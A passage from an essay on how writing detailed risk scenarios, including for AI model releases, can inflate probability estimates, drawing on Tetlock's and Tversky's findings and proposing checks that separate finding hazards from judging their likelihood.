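These results suggest that a procedure can broaden a list of possibilities without making their probabilities more accurate. They also suggest checking whether people follow the procedure, because a team that claims to have used a fault tree may have drawn the tree after writing its scenarios. The arithmetic correction applies only partly to AI scenarios, because the analysts' problem had a fixed set of answers whose probabilities had to add up to one, whereas a list of AI scenarios is never complete.

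### How scenarios can distort forecasts

The strongest evidence against scenario exercises comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experiments in which experts judged how likely possible futures were, such as Quebec leaving Canada, before and after working through detailed scenarios. Afterwards they gave too much probability to too many futures at once. Their forecasts tended to get worse, especially among the open-minded experts who otherwise forecast best.

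Detail makes an event easier to imagine, and people take that ease as a sign that the event is likely. But each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 33% chance, though a reader who finds every step believable may well estimate 70%.

Breaking an event into parts can also raise people's estimates of its probability. In an experiment described in *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people estimated that 58% of deaths are from natural causes. Others estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

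Here is an invented case for an AI model. A panel estimates the worst thing that will happen in the year after release, so exactly one of the four outcomes has to occur:

| Worst outcome in the year | Before writing scenarios | After | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Criminals misuse the model | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| An AI agent causes an accident | 6% | 15% | 12% |
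| Someone steals the model | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 125% | 100% |

The panel considered each harm in turn, thought of reasons why it could happen, and raised its estimate without lowering the others enough. Only the estimate for "no serious harm" fell, by 5 points, while the three harms gained 30 between them. Rescaling makes the estimates add up to 100% again, but leaves the chance of serious harm at 40%, twice the panel's first answer. That could be right if the panel learned something from the exercise, but the same numbers could result if the exercise only made the harms more vivid.

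The error is harder to see with rare harms. Suppose a team raises the probability of each of ten mutually exclusive scenarios from 0.1% to 0.5%. The total rises from 1% to 5%, which is five times too high if the first estimates were right, but still far below 100%. If the team still gives a 99% chance that none will happen, its probabilities add up to 104%, which is easy to mistake for a rounding error. Tetlock could also wait to see what happened in Canada, but nobody can wait long enough to check a yearly probability of 0.1%.

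### Are finding and judging separate tasks?

Supporters of scenario teams can answer that Tetlock tested the wrong thing, because the teams' main job is to find ways of causing harm, and other people can estimate the probabilities later. Someone can correct an inflated probability, but a scenario that nobody wrote down is usually treated as having no chance of happening. The students and mechanics who were given the cut fault tree likewise allowed little for the causes missing from it.

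The ammonia exercise partly supports this. All seven teams found the same main hazards, but the six that estimated frequencies gave very different numbers, so skill at finding hazards doesn't guarantee agreement on how likely they are. Although finding and judging are different tasks, the truck arm estimates show that the first affects the second. One team estimated a far higher frequency than the rest because it had looked for more causes. It may have found real causes that the others had missed, or its own detail may have misled it, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

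The reply therefore holds only if the exercise keeps the two apart in practice. The commissioner can ask estimators for the total probability of a type of harm before they read any scenarios, and make them explain any large increase in their estimate afterwards. It can also give them a plain summary of each scenario instead of the full story.

A commissioner can easily test whether the wording of scenarios affects the estimates. Suppose there are 36 scenarios and 20 estimators. Each estimator reads a random half of the scenarios as two-line summaries and the other half as full narratives, which gives 360 estimates of each kind. Both versions of a scenario must contain the same essential facts. If the estimates from the narratives are typically twice as high, the vivid detail is inflating them, and the risk estimate should use the summaries. This test doesn't involve comparing estimates with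 actual disasters, so it suits AI better than Tetlock's method does.

Another check is to compare each team's ratings of its own scenarios with the other teams' ratings. A team knows its own scenarios best, but it has also spent the most time imagining them. If each team rates its own scenarios several times higher than the other teams do, the commissioner should ask what it knows that the others don't. If the team can point to evidence, such as an interview or a test result, the commissioner should give its estimate weight. Otherwise, the risk assessment should show the total both with and without the team's estimates of its own scenarios.
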